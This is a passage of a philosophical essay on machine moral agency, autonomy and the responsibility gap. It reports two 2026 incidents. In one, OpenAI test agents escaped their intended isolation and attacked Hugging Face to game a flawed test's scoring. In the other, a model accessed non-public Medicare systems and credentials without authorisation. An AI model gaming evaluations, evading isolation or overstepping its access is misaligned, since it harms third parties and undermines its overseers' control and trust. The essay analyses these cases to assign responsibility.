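| Case | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | None of the three |
| Remotely piloted drone | Low, mainly navigation, take-off and landing | None of its own, since the pilot makes the moral decisions | Operational morality |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Moderate, but only for cleaning floors | None, although designers can add safety features | Operational morality |
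| Autonomous weapon | High within its mission | From none to a limited ability to apply the rules of war | Operational or functional morality |
| Current AI agent | High on many long computer tasks | Broad knowledge of ethics, with unreliable effects on conduct | Functional morality, unevenly |

The drone's use needs much closer moral assessment than the vacuum cleaner's, although the drone has less autonomy. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* says the uncrewed military systems in Iraq and Afghanistan were generally remote-controlled, with limited automation for functions such as take-off and landing. Lin and colleagues counted the Predator, one of Sullins's telerobots, as a robot because it made some navigational decisions, but that didn't make it a likely candidate for blame.

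An autonomous weapon is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues thought that designers could begin with the laws of war and an army's rules of engagement, because these already exist in writing and the first robots would have narrow tasks. A robot built this way would have operational morality. But they admitted that people may dispute how a law applies in a given situation. A battlefield is also a poor example of a closed environment, even if the robot has only one job there. For example, a weapon with a rule against firing on soldiers who surrender has to tell, perhaps through smoke, whether a soldier has raised his arms to surrender or to throw something.

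Gomila and Amengual use Arkin's design for military robots to separate two projects. One is to keep a robot's behaviour within what is permissible, so that it does not, for example, kill innocent people or attack its own side. The other is to give a robot the abilities it would need to take part in moral relationships. They think these abilities include motivation of its own and moral emotions, and they reserve the term "moral autonomy" for robots that have them. A weapon that always obeyed the laws of war would achieve Arkin's aim but might still lack moral autonomy.

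One widely used measure for current AI agents is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but considered values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The time horizon measures ability, and autonomy only indirectly. A model could finish a 16-hour task in one hour, or its user could make it ask for approval at every step. The result suggests how much work people could hand over, but it doesn't show how much control they have given up or how ethically sensitive the model is.

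### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of them, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack.

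The agents were taking a computer security test, and mistakes in the test made many of their tasks impossible. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. It also found agents who recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI programs to read the enormous records and warned that these programs were often unreliable, so we should treat the details with some caution.

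These agents were autonomous in every engineering sense. No person directly controlled them, which is what Sullins requires, and their actions are hard to describe without mentioning aims. One agent gave assignments to many others, but it was more like a manager allocating work than an operator steering a drone. Lin and colleagues would not have called the agents robots, because the agents had no moving parts, but did regard a computer character that runs by itself as at least partly autonomous. The agents were also highly autonomous by Hew's measure, because they joined the attack without asking a person first.

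Floridi and Sanders would probably count these agents as moral agents at the level of their messages, because the agents interacted, worked without constant prompting, changed their methods when others found something useful, and harmed a company. Someone who studied the model behind an agent might see only fixed settings that turned each new message into the next action. At that level the agent would no longer seem adaptable, just as Menace didn't once we could see into its matchboxes. Studying the agents at either level wouldn't show whether anything deserved blame.

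We can't tell from the incident whether the agents were autonomous in Kant's sense. If everyone tampered with the scoring whenever a test was too hard, test results would mean nothing, so the agents' conduct violates his rule. But people who cheat in exams violate it too, and they are still autonomous. We would need to know whether the agents could have considered this objection and given up their aim because of it. One agent refused to take part after describing the activity as malicious. That is some evidence that an ethical consideration can change what such a system does, but the refusal could also have been a habit from training.

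The agents are just as hard to place on the sensitivity scale. Allen's description of functional morality includes both detecting what matters and choosing accordingly, but the agents that noted the attack was out of bounds joined it anyway. Even their detection wasn't clearly ethical, since a student may know that the rules forbid looking at the marking scheme without thinking about who would be wronged. A model could therefore score well on questions about ethics and not act on its answers, so we need separate evidence about its answers and its actions.

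This partly supports Wallach and Allen. The agents acted outside their assigned tasks, and no person was deciding each step, so self-restraint would have helped. But giving them more ethical information might not have prevented the attack, since some had already noted that it was out of bounds. Keeping them isolated, as OpenAI had intended, would have prevented them from coordinating, whatever they understood.

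Judging the agents one by one would raise another problem. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) imagine questioning a robot about a bad act and being told that an exact copy did it. Engineers would normally update both machines, since both have the same fault. If robots were moral agents, this would mean treating the innocent one as guilty for what it would have done in the other's place. Likewise, if OpenAI changed a model after the attack, the change would affect every future agent running on it, including any that would have refused to join. That is a sensible way to repair a product, but we wouldn't treat people like this. Copies might still be separate moral agents, as identical twins are, but anyone blaming an AI agent would have to say whether they meant the model or a single run of it.

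### Autonomy without ethical sensitivity

A hypothetical fishing vessel with no crew stays at sea for ten years. It finds fish, avoids storms, repairs its own engine and never contacts its owners. It detects anything that could damage its hull, but its program doesn't distinguish a swimmer from a patch of seaweed, and one summer it runs over three people.

The vessel's autonomy makes it urgent to assess what it does, since nobody is on board to stop it. Its owners should also have given it a way to avoid swimmers. But we have no more reason to blame the vessel than to blame a drifting log. If it could stay at sea for fifty years, it would be five times as autonomous by Hew's measure and might kill more people, but we would still have no more reason to blame it.

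Wallach can accept this because, according to Yale Scientific, he thinks moral agency grows with autonomy and sensitivity together. Like Asaro, who placed robots on a continuum of moral agency, he expects the change to be gradual. The vessel is a counterexample to the simpler claim that more autonomy always means more moral agency, but it also raises a doubt about Wallach's view. Suppose the owners install a device that recognises swimmers and steers away from them. The vessel is now safer and responds to something that matters morally, but we still wouldn't blame it if the device failed. Greater autonomy and sensitivity may bring a machine closer to deserving blame only if "sensitivity" includes understanding why people's lives matter.

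McDermott went further and imagined a completely autonomous robot that can make an informed choice between morally different options but doesn't care about the difference. St Amant and colleagues compare it to a man called John, who knows right from wrong but can't care about anything. They say we would worry about having John in society even if he had always behaved perfectly, and they conclude that such a robot is not a moral agent. The worry is reasonable, but it is about whether we could trust John. It doesn't show that he can't do wrong, and they themselves count amoral agents as moral agents in a footnote. Like the psychopath who plans a murder, and unlike the fishing vessel, John would understand what he was doing.

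A human soldier may have much less autonomy than the vessel in the engineer's sense, because an officer can tell him over the radio where to go, when to stop and when to fire. Yet if the officer orders him to shoot a prisoner, he can recognise that this is wrong and refuse, and we would blame him if he obeyed. Lin and colleagues ask whether a military robot should be able to disobey an order to fire a missile at a house if it calculates that the civilians inside greatly outnumber the insurgents. A robot that refused because it understood what the missile would do to those people would be a better candidate for moral agency than the vessel, even if an officer controlled almost everything else it did.

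## Who is responsible for what the machine does

If a machine can't deserve blame, it seems natural to blame the people who made it or put it to work. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this would sometimes be unjust, because nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning. Such a machine could cause a serious injury for which no person was responsible. Floridi and Sanders would call the machine accountable, meaning that it was the source of the harm, but the victim would still have nobody to blame.

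### The robot that learned to gallop

Matthias begins with how we usually divide responsibility between makers and users. If someone uses a candle in the ordinary way and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With a more complicated machine, the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. This gives her control over it, and responsibility comes with the control. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement:

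1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
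4. So we can't justly hold either of them responsible for those things.

He adds that we won't stop using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of his examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and one day it runs into a small child and injures him. Nobody at Sony programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. In another example, a lift that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but still not know what the lift will do on a particular morning.

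The second premise is true of particular events, but makers can often predict the general kind of harm. Sony couldn't have known that AIBO would hit this child on this day, but anyone could guess that a robot that experiments with running around a flat will eventually hit somebody. Matthias says that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle who is responsible because it is no guarantee against errors. But if a drug company knew that its tablets would harm one patient in a thousand and sold them without a warning, we would blame it, even though it couldn't have known which patients would be harmed.

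Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". The maker's responsibility seems to cover most of the cases that would worry us, though. If the maker did give a warning and everyone took reasonable care, the remaining harm looks like an ordinary accident. Matthias accepts that accidents happen without anyone being to blame. His example is a technician who loses a Mars rover in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm with a radio delay of 20 minutes. Society bears the loss. Such accidents happened before learning machines, which may make them more common and more serious.

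It can also be hard to place responsibility when the machine doesn't learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing display and a weak response to the first reports. No single person's mistake would have been enough to cause the overdoses. Many people had done something wrong, which is the opposite of Matthias's problem, and the difficulty was deciding how much blame each deserved.

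### The soldiers who surrendered

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines a pilotless aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a targeting error. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime.

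Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies at least this much respect, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows that accidents happen, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible, and he argues that the aircraft would be such a weapon.

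The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns, the more its choices reflect its experience instead of their work. Sparrow compares them to the parents of a grown-up child. The commanding officer knowingly took a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire that may land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow thinks that the more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He also rules out blaming the aircraft itself, because we couldn't punish it.

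His conclusion is about future weapons. He accepts that existing weapons are enough like artillery that we can hold the officer responsible. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles become too fast for human decisions and enemies learn to jam the radio link.

Sparrow's argument relies on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems false. If a woman hires a man to kill her husband, we blame both of them fully, even though the killer makes his own decision. Blaming one person doesn't require blaming another less. An officer who sends out a weapon that makes its own choices may still be responsible for what it chooses, particularly if he had reason to expect a bad choice.

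Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commander doesn't fully control but don't understand enough to be responsible for them. The comparison helps him defend his argument against *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which finds it flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Child soldiers show that someone can make real decisions without being responsible for them, which a critic might deny.

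But the comparison with child soldiers also creates a problem for Sparrow. If a commander gives rifles to ten-year-olds and they shoot civilians, most of us would blame him at least as much as if he had sent adults. He couldn't excuse himself by saying he had no control over the children, because sending armed children he couldn't control is what he did wrong. Sparrow could reply that the commander is responsible for using children but not for each death, though it is hard to see why the families of the dead should accept that distinction.

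Others have looked for someone to take responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept it in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. The families would then have somebody to question, and the office-holder would have a good reason to refuse a weapon she didn't trust. But agreeing to take the blame wouldn't make her deserve it. If she had done everything right and the weapon still bombed the prisoners, she could owe the families an explanation and compensation without having committed a war crime.

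### What the designer can see

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They use Floridi and Sanders's method but distinguish two levels of abstraction, the user's view of the program (LoA1) and the designer's (LoA2). The designer can see the table that controls what the program does, and Grodzinsky and her colleagues classify such tables as unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

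For example, the care robot that withheld the painkillers might have a line in its table that keeps the drawer shut if less than four hours have passed since the last recorded dose. If the table is unmodifiable, that line stays the same whatever happens to the patients. If the table is modifiable, the robot might be able to change the four hours to three or five after seeing how patients fared. If the table is fully modifiable, the robot could rewrite any line, perhaps including the ones that determine how it learns.

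All three robots might seem to the old woman to be making decisions, but the designer can see that the first only looks up an answer. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

The harder case is an artificial agent that can fully modify the table controlling its behavior. "The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents" (2008) accepts that such an agent might be capable of learning* and intentionality*, and so meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. The asterisks mark these as terms for what an artificial agent can do, which need not match human learning or intention. Even if an agent meets those conditions, the paper argues, its designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

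The designer's level of abstraction gives a good reason to agree. Somebody decided that the robot could rewrite its rules about an old woman's medicine, chose its first rules and what it would learn from, and judged it ready to leave the laboratory. None of these decisions is visible at LoA1. As with Johnson's worm program, a designer who can't predict the robot's future rules takes a greater risk by releasing it. She should test it for longer or limit what it can change, so unpredictability is a poor excuse afterwards. This is also the best answer to Matthias, who treats unpredictability as something that happens to designers, although they often choose it.

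Someone can have "strong" responsibility for a harm without being to blame for it. Suppose the designer tested the robot for two years, set sensible limits and warned the hospital about the remaining risk, and the robot still found a harmful rule that no expert had thought of. She ought to explain what happened and fix it, but it would be harsh to call her a wrongdoer.

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies (2015)* takes a stricter position and says it confirms the claims of Grodzinsky and colleagues. It proposes a test, starting with the example of a mousetrap, which follows rules people gave it. The test asks where a system's rules came from, then where that source got its own rules, and so on. If every such chain reaches people outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent and those people are responsible for it. A program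 that learns may rewrite many of its rules, but people wrote the unchanging part that does the rewriting, so they still have all the responsibility.

The paper also considers whether responsibility might fade over many generations of machines building machines. It answers that a mousetrap remains a mousetrap, and the people who started the chain remain responsible, however many machines came in between. This is persuasive for a mousetrap, because those people knew what they would get, but less so for a product that nobody could have foreseen.

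The test has two weaknesses. First, like Bringsjord's argument about PERI, it could exclude human beings too, so the paper stipulates that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules. This gives the intended result for people, but it doesn't explain how they become suppliers of their rules or why a machine couldn't do the same. The second weakness is the inference from "the machine has no responsibility" to "people have all of it". When lightning burns down a house, the lightning isn't responsible, and usually nobody else is either. Matthias could agree that machines are never responsible and still believe in the responsibility gap.

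### Keeping machines tied to people

Johnson and Miller thought the debate was partly about how people should choose to describe computers. They treated it as a struggle over what independently behaving computer systems mean to us, rather than an attempt to discover the systems' true status. They drew on the idea of interpretive flexibility, from studies of technology, which holds that different groups can understand and use the same device differently. A level of abstraction may suit a programmer modelling a system but be dangerous elsewhere, because it can hide the people who make the system work. They concluded that we should describe computer systems in ways that keep them tied to the people who create and deploy them.

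A hospital could report that "the robot withheld her medicine" or that "we used a robot that couldn't correct a mistaken record". Both statements are true of the care robot, but the first leads us to ask what went wrong inside the machine, and the second who bought it and whether anyone had tested it.

Calling a robot a moral agent wouldn't make it understand pain. But the dispute between Floridi and Sanders and their critics is partly about how to use the term, which the facts don't settle. In such cases, it is reasonable to consider the effects of using it.

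A defender of Floridi and Sanders can answer that naming the machine as the source of a harm doesn't excuse anyone. An investigator who finds that a faulty brake caused a crash can then look into the company that made it. Calling the robot accountable could likewise lead us to its designers, as long as we keep investigating. So Johnson and Miller need evidence that people stop investigating once they hold a robot accountable.

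Some evidence suggests that people misjudge who is making a robot's decisions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie, controlled by experimenters who were out of sight, judged a timed game. Participants had to find seven items to win and always found more, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many became annoyed and argued with it. Of the participants, 71 per cent believed Robovie was acting entirely on its own. Afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot at least somewhat accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable at all.

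These people blamed a machine for a decision that a human had made, which is the kind of mistake Johnson and Miller feared. But the experimenters had hidden themselves, so we can't tell from the result how participants would have divided the blame if they had known that a human was in control. The result supports being open about who controls a machine more clearly than it supports avoiding the term "moral agent".

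### Could we punish a robot?

Sparrow thinks punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer, so he denies that we could punish the aircraft that bombed the prisoners. An army could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but unless the robot suffered, this would only satisfy our wish for revenge. We would also have to care enough about its suffering to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but Sparrow points out that such a robot would defeat this purpose because we would have to mourn it as we mourn a soldier.

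The Gradient argues that punishing a robot isn't absurd even if it feels no pain. A robot that works among people will sometimes make mistakes, and to learn from people's criticism it needs "machine guilt", an internal state that represents what it did as wrong, records how wrong it was and changes how it evaluates similar actions in future. Suppose Sparrow's aircraft attacked because other enemy soldiers had recently pretended to surrender and then opened fire. A reprimand might lead it to give that incident less weight the next time it saw white flags.

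Whether this would be punishment depends on what punishment is for. If the purpose is to prevent another massacre, a reprimand that works is enough. But an engineer might get the same result by retraining the aircraft, and we would call that a repair. We would have more reason to call it punishment if the aircraft changed because it understood the criticism. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, machine guilt seems inadequate, since a dead prisoner's mother would hardly feel that justice had been done because the aircraft had revised its estimates.

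According to The Gradient, Danaher feared that this unsatisfied wish for retribution might lead people to turn on a programmer or manufacturer who had done nothing wrong. One answer is to make commanding officers strictly liable, so that they answer for any improper harm whether or not they were at fault. Officers would then use the weapons more carefully. This seems fair if the army compensates the families, but much less fair if the officer goes to prison, and Sparrow objected to that kind of unfairness.

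### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent caused a much smaller harm, but people still had to decide who was responsible for it. OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble finding the figures and took steps that OpenAI had not authorised. It got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records.

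OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government then took several more days to get the message to the national cyber security centre (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*).

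A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the company's head, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

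Nobody suggested questioning the model. That shows whom people turn to when a machine does something wrong, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't a moral agent. Parliaments also question a company's directors when an employee breaks the law, and employees are moral agents. The fact that nobody suggested questioning the model doesn't refute Matthias either, since he denied only that holding someone responsible would always be fair, not that we could find someone.

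In this case it seems fair to blame people at OpenAI, at least for the delay. From August onwards, they knew what had happened and decided whom to tell and when, so blaming them doesn't require any theory of artificial agents. The breach itself is more difficult, because nobody at OpenAI told the model to break in and Kwon called it accidental, though he also said it should not have happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in a way it wasn't meant to. He said this had allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

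OpenAI therefore didn't need to predict what its model would do in order to have some control over it. It could watch the model and step in, much as Grodzinsky and colleagues would expect of a designer. Whether OpenAI should have had such an alarm in June depends on what it knew then about the risk. The government's review might have helped answer this, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government released only the recommendations, not the findings.

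The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that companies will have to report such incidents and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government will also consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Știrile ProTV, a company would commit this offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful activity and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

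This offence would avoid Matthias's problem in most cases, because prosecutors would only have to show that the company had left out a precaution it should have taken, not that anyone had controlled or predicted the particular act. But if a company had taken every reasonable precaution and its model still broke into a hospital's computers and shut down a ward, the company would not have committed the offence. The law could still make it pay for the damage, but a patient's family might have to accept that nobody had wronged them.

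## Machine ethics and roboethics

Roboethics, the ethics of designing, making and using robots, deals mainly with the duties of people. It developed alongside machine ethics, often in the same journals. An offence Australia is considering would likewise apply to companies that build AI models, not to the models themselves.

### An ethics for roboticists

The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics", as Capurro (2011) recounts in *The Quest for Roboethics*. It came into official use in January 2004 at an Italian School of Robotics symposium. Veruggio and Fiorella Operto later wrote the opening article in *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), the issue of the International Review of Information Ethics that also contained Sullins's paper. They reported that a growing number of roboticists felt responsible for the effects of their work and had begun to develop an applied ethics for their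 field with scholars from the humanities. This work led to the Roboethics Roadmap, which Veruggio prepared for EURON, a European network of robotics researchers.

The European Union also supported a project called ETHICBOTS, which ran from 2005 to 2008. It studied people's dealings with software agents, with robots that share their surroundings, and with bionic devices inside their bodies. Capurro lists the problems it set out to identify:

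- how to preserve human identity and integrity;
- when to take precautions against uncertain risks;
- economic and social discrimination;
- the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems;
- responsibility for military uses, including unintended ones;
- the effects of intellectual and emotional bonds between people and machines.

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, had a technical committee on roboethics as well.

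Most of these problems would remain even if nobody ever built a moral agent. The people who had the reminder robot tell an old woman "You don't love me anymore" were capable of wronging her, even if the robot was not. Capurro thinks such dealings between people and robots raise questions that are less ambitious in theory than whether machines can be moral, but more important in practice. He also notes that "ethics of robots" can mean either thinking ethically about robots or trying to make robots think ethically, and says that people sometimes blur the two.

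### Why Asaro wanted one robot ethics

Asaro wanted to study three things together: the ethics built into robots, the conduct of the people around them, and the treatment of robots. He saw them as parts of the larger question of how to distribute moral responsibility when people and machines act together in what he called a socio-technical system.

In a later version of the paper, Asaro describes a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. It could serve patients in order of arrival, but if a drug ran short during an epidemic, the hospital might want the robot to compare the patients' needs. Reasonable people disagree about what is fair in such cases, so a hospital that programs the robot with its existing policy is enforcing one answer to a moral question. Asaro adds that policies already protect individuals from the burden of deciding, because a pharmacist can say she is only following the rules,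 and a robot could protect a whole hospital in the same way.

The example supports Asaro's case for combining the ethics inside robots with the ethics of the people around them. Someone who examined only the robot's rule could overlook the managers who chose it, and examining only the staff on duty might show that none of them had decided anything. The ethics of how people treat robots is harder to include, because we could work out whether it is wrong to kick the dispensing robot without knowing who is responsible for its rule. Asaro connects the two questions by saying that a full moral agent would have rights as well as responsibilities, but this connection matters only if someone builds such an agent.

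Asaro proposed starting with legal liability. Courts can hold a company responsible for a dangerous product without first agreeing on a moral theory or on what moral agency is. They also have experience dividing responsibility among many parties. His main aim was to prevent robots from doing harm, and he considered their moral status secondary.

He thought that something that acts could be between amoral and a full moral agent, as children are. They can't sign contracts, and we don't hold them fully responsible for what they do. He described steps that robots might take from being amoral to being full moral agents. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, match these steps roughly to Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, dividing the explicit agents in two. The table applies the steps to the hospital robot.

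| Asaro's step | What the robot might do | Moor's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Carry drugs wherever a nurse sends it | Ethical-impact agent |
| Moral significance | Give the last dose to whoever came first | Implicit agent |
| Moral intelligence | Compare patients' needs, using principles its designers chose | Explicit agent in one area |
| Dynamic moral intelligence | Learn from experience and revise those principles | Explicit agent in almost any area |
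| Full moral autonomy | Evaluate its own ethical system and answer for what it does | Full agent |

Asaro's categories match Formosa and Ryan's least closely on dynamic moral intelligence. Asaro means the ability to learn new ethical lessons, whereas Formosa and Ryan mean the ability to deal with almost any moral situation. A robot could keep learning about the fair distribution of drugs without knowing anything about promises or privacy.

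It is also doubtful that the lower steps are degrees of moral agency. Asaro points out that a hospital could roll dice to decide who gets the last dose, and the choice would still have moral weight. In 2006 he said that the weight of the choice mattered here, not the morality of the decider. In the later version he says almost the opposite, that morality is about the decision-maker, so a hurricane that kills people isn't a moral agent. On that view a robot that hands out drugs by lot is no more of a moral agent than the dice are, yet Asaro still describes such robots as having a "simplistic kind of moral agency". This is hard to reconcile with his warning that people will be tempted to call robots moral agents too early and so avoid responsibility for what they do through the robots.

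### Tools and agents

The relation between the two fields depends partly on whether we regard robots as tools or as agents. If they are tools, machine ethics is a branch of roboethics, because designers who give a robot ethical rules are carrying out their own duties, as they do when they fit a guard to a saw. If some robots are moral agents, we also have to ask what those robots ought to do, which may differ from what their makers want, and what people owe them in return.

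Torrance's case for a "paraethics" doesn't depend on robots being full moral agents, so machine ethics can be worthwhile even if robots are only tools. A robot nurse can still frighten or mislead a patient. Its designers therefore have to decide how it should behave towards her, even if they never think of it as having duties.

Many writers at the time used the names interchangeably. Moor's 2006 paper was about "machine ethics", but in Philosophy Now in 2009 he described explicit ethical agents as "more central to robot ethics". Several papers at the 2005 AAAI symposium on machine ethics had "ethical robots" or "autonomous robots" in their titles.

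By 2018, the terms "machine ethics" and "roboethics" could also mark opposite sides of an argument. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) count robot ethicists among the critics of machine ethics and side with those critics.

### The case for moral machines, and the replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and about more than safety. This is close to Moor's explicit agent, so they are not asking whether a robot could deserve blame. They say machine ethicists have offered six reasons for building such robots, but they discuss seven and reject them all. Formosa and Ryan defend most of these reasons.

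One reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals, homes and wars. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home doesn't need to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan agree that Corti and toasters have no moral role. They argue that driverless cars do, because a car that can't avoid a crash may have to choose whom to hit before a person could take over.

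Another reason is that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we have always dealt with dangerous machines by making them safer or limiting where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and nobody takes a chainsaw into a nursery. Calling a safe robot "moral" also invites people to believe that it cares about them. Formosa and Ryan accept that robots should be safe, but they list three situations in which safety isn't enough:

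1. Someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing.
2. The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
3. Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse treatment.

They add that a robot needs moral reasoning in these situations only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

The first situation doesn't seem to call for much moral reasoning. A robot that pulls people out of a river needs strength, speed and an instruction to rescue anyone who falls in. Formosa and Ryan themselves discuss an experiment by Alan Winfield in which a robot tried to stop others from falling into a hole but couldn't save them all. Keith Miller and colleagues had commented that the robot would need to be more capable, not more ethical, to solve this problem.

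Choices between people are harder, since even a very capable robot may have two patients and only one bed. But they don't clearly require a machine that reasons either. Formosa and Ryan give, as an example of a simple explicit agent, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it must crash, swerves towards the smaller number because that will maximise happiness. A car that was just instructed to swerve towards the smaller number would hit the same people. Somebody has to make the moral choice in advance, but an engineer could do that.

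The argument from complexity is meant to rule this out, because nobody can predict everything a complex robot will do or meet. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend restricting where such machines work. The designers of AlphaGo couldn't predict its next move, but this was harmless because it only played the board game Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment" and gave the example of a dishwasher, which can't hit anyone because it washes plates inside a box. Formosa and Ryan object that confining driverless cars to special roads would leave everyone else exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. If driverless cars are safer, that is a good reason not to confine them, but their safety would come mostly from better driving rather than better ethics.

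Machine ethicists also hope that a moral robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that we can tell the robot what counts as wrongdoing. In their example, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary alcohol lock can't consider her situation at all, so a car that could do so would be an improvement. They are right about the lock, but an override button that recorded its use would also let her get away.

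The most ambitious claim is that machines would be better at morality than we are. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that we could recognise a better moral reasoner only if we already had a standard of right answers, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan, again using the example of the car, argue that a driver about to crash acts on instinct, whereas a computer has time to weigh moral considerations. They think it is better to weigh them whether or not there are objective moral truths.

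This holds only if the computer takes them into account well. A self-driving car that applied a bad principle could do more harm than a frightened driver. Formosa and Ryan have a stronger answer to the worry about lost skills. They argue that we can keep practising on the many moral decisions we don't hand over, such as how to treat our friends.

Public trust is a weak argument for either side. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that advocates describe these robots as too unpredictable to control by ordinary means, yet ask the public to trust them. Formosa and Ryan concede that moral reasoning could reduce trust. For instance, a care robot might have moral reasons to deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine, and might act on them.

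The remaining reason given for building moral machines is that we would learn about morality by trying. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because human moral judgement depends heavily on emotion, circumstances and evolution, and ethical theories leave much of that out. Formosa and Ryan answer that the Andersons' MedEthEx produced a principle that they say nobody had stated before. This supports building such programs in a laboratory, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't oppose. They ask for a moratorium only on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, partly so that academics can study the issues.

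### Disagreement and servitude

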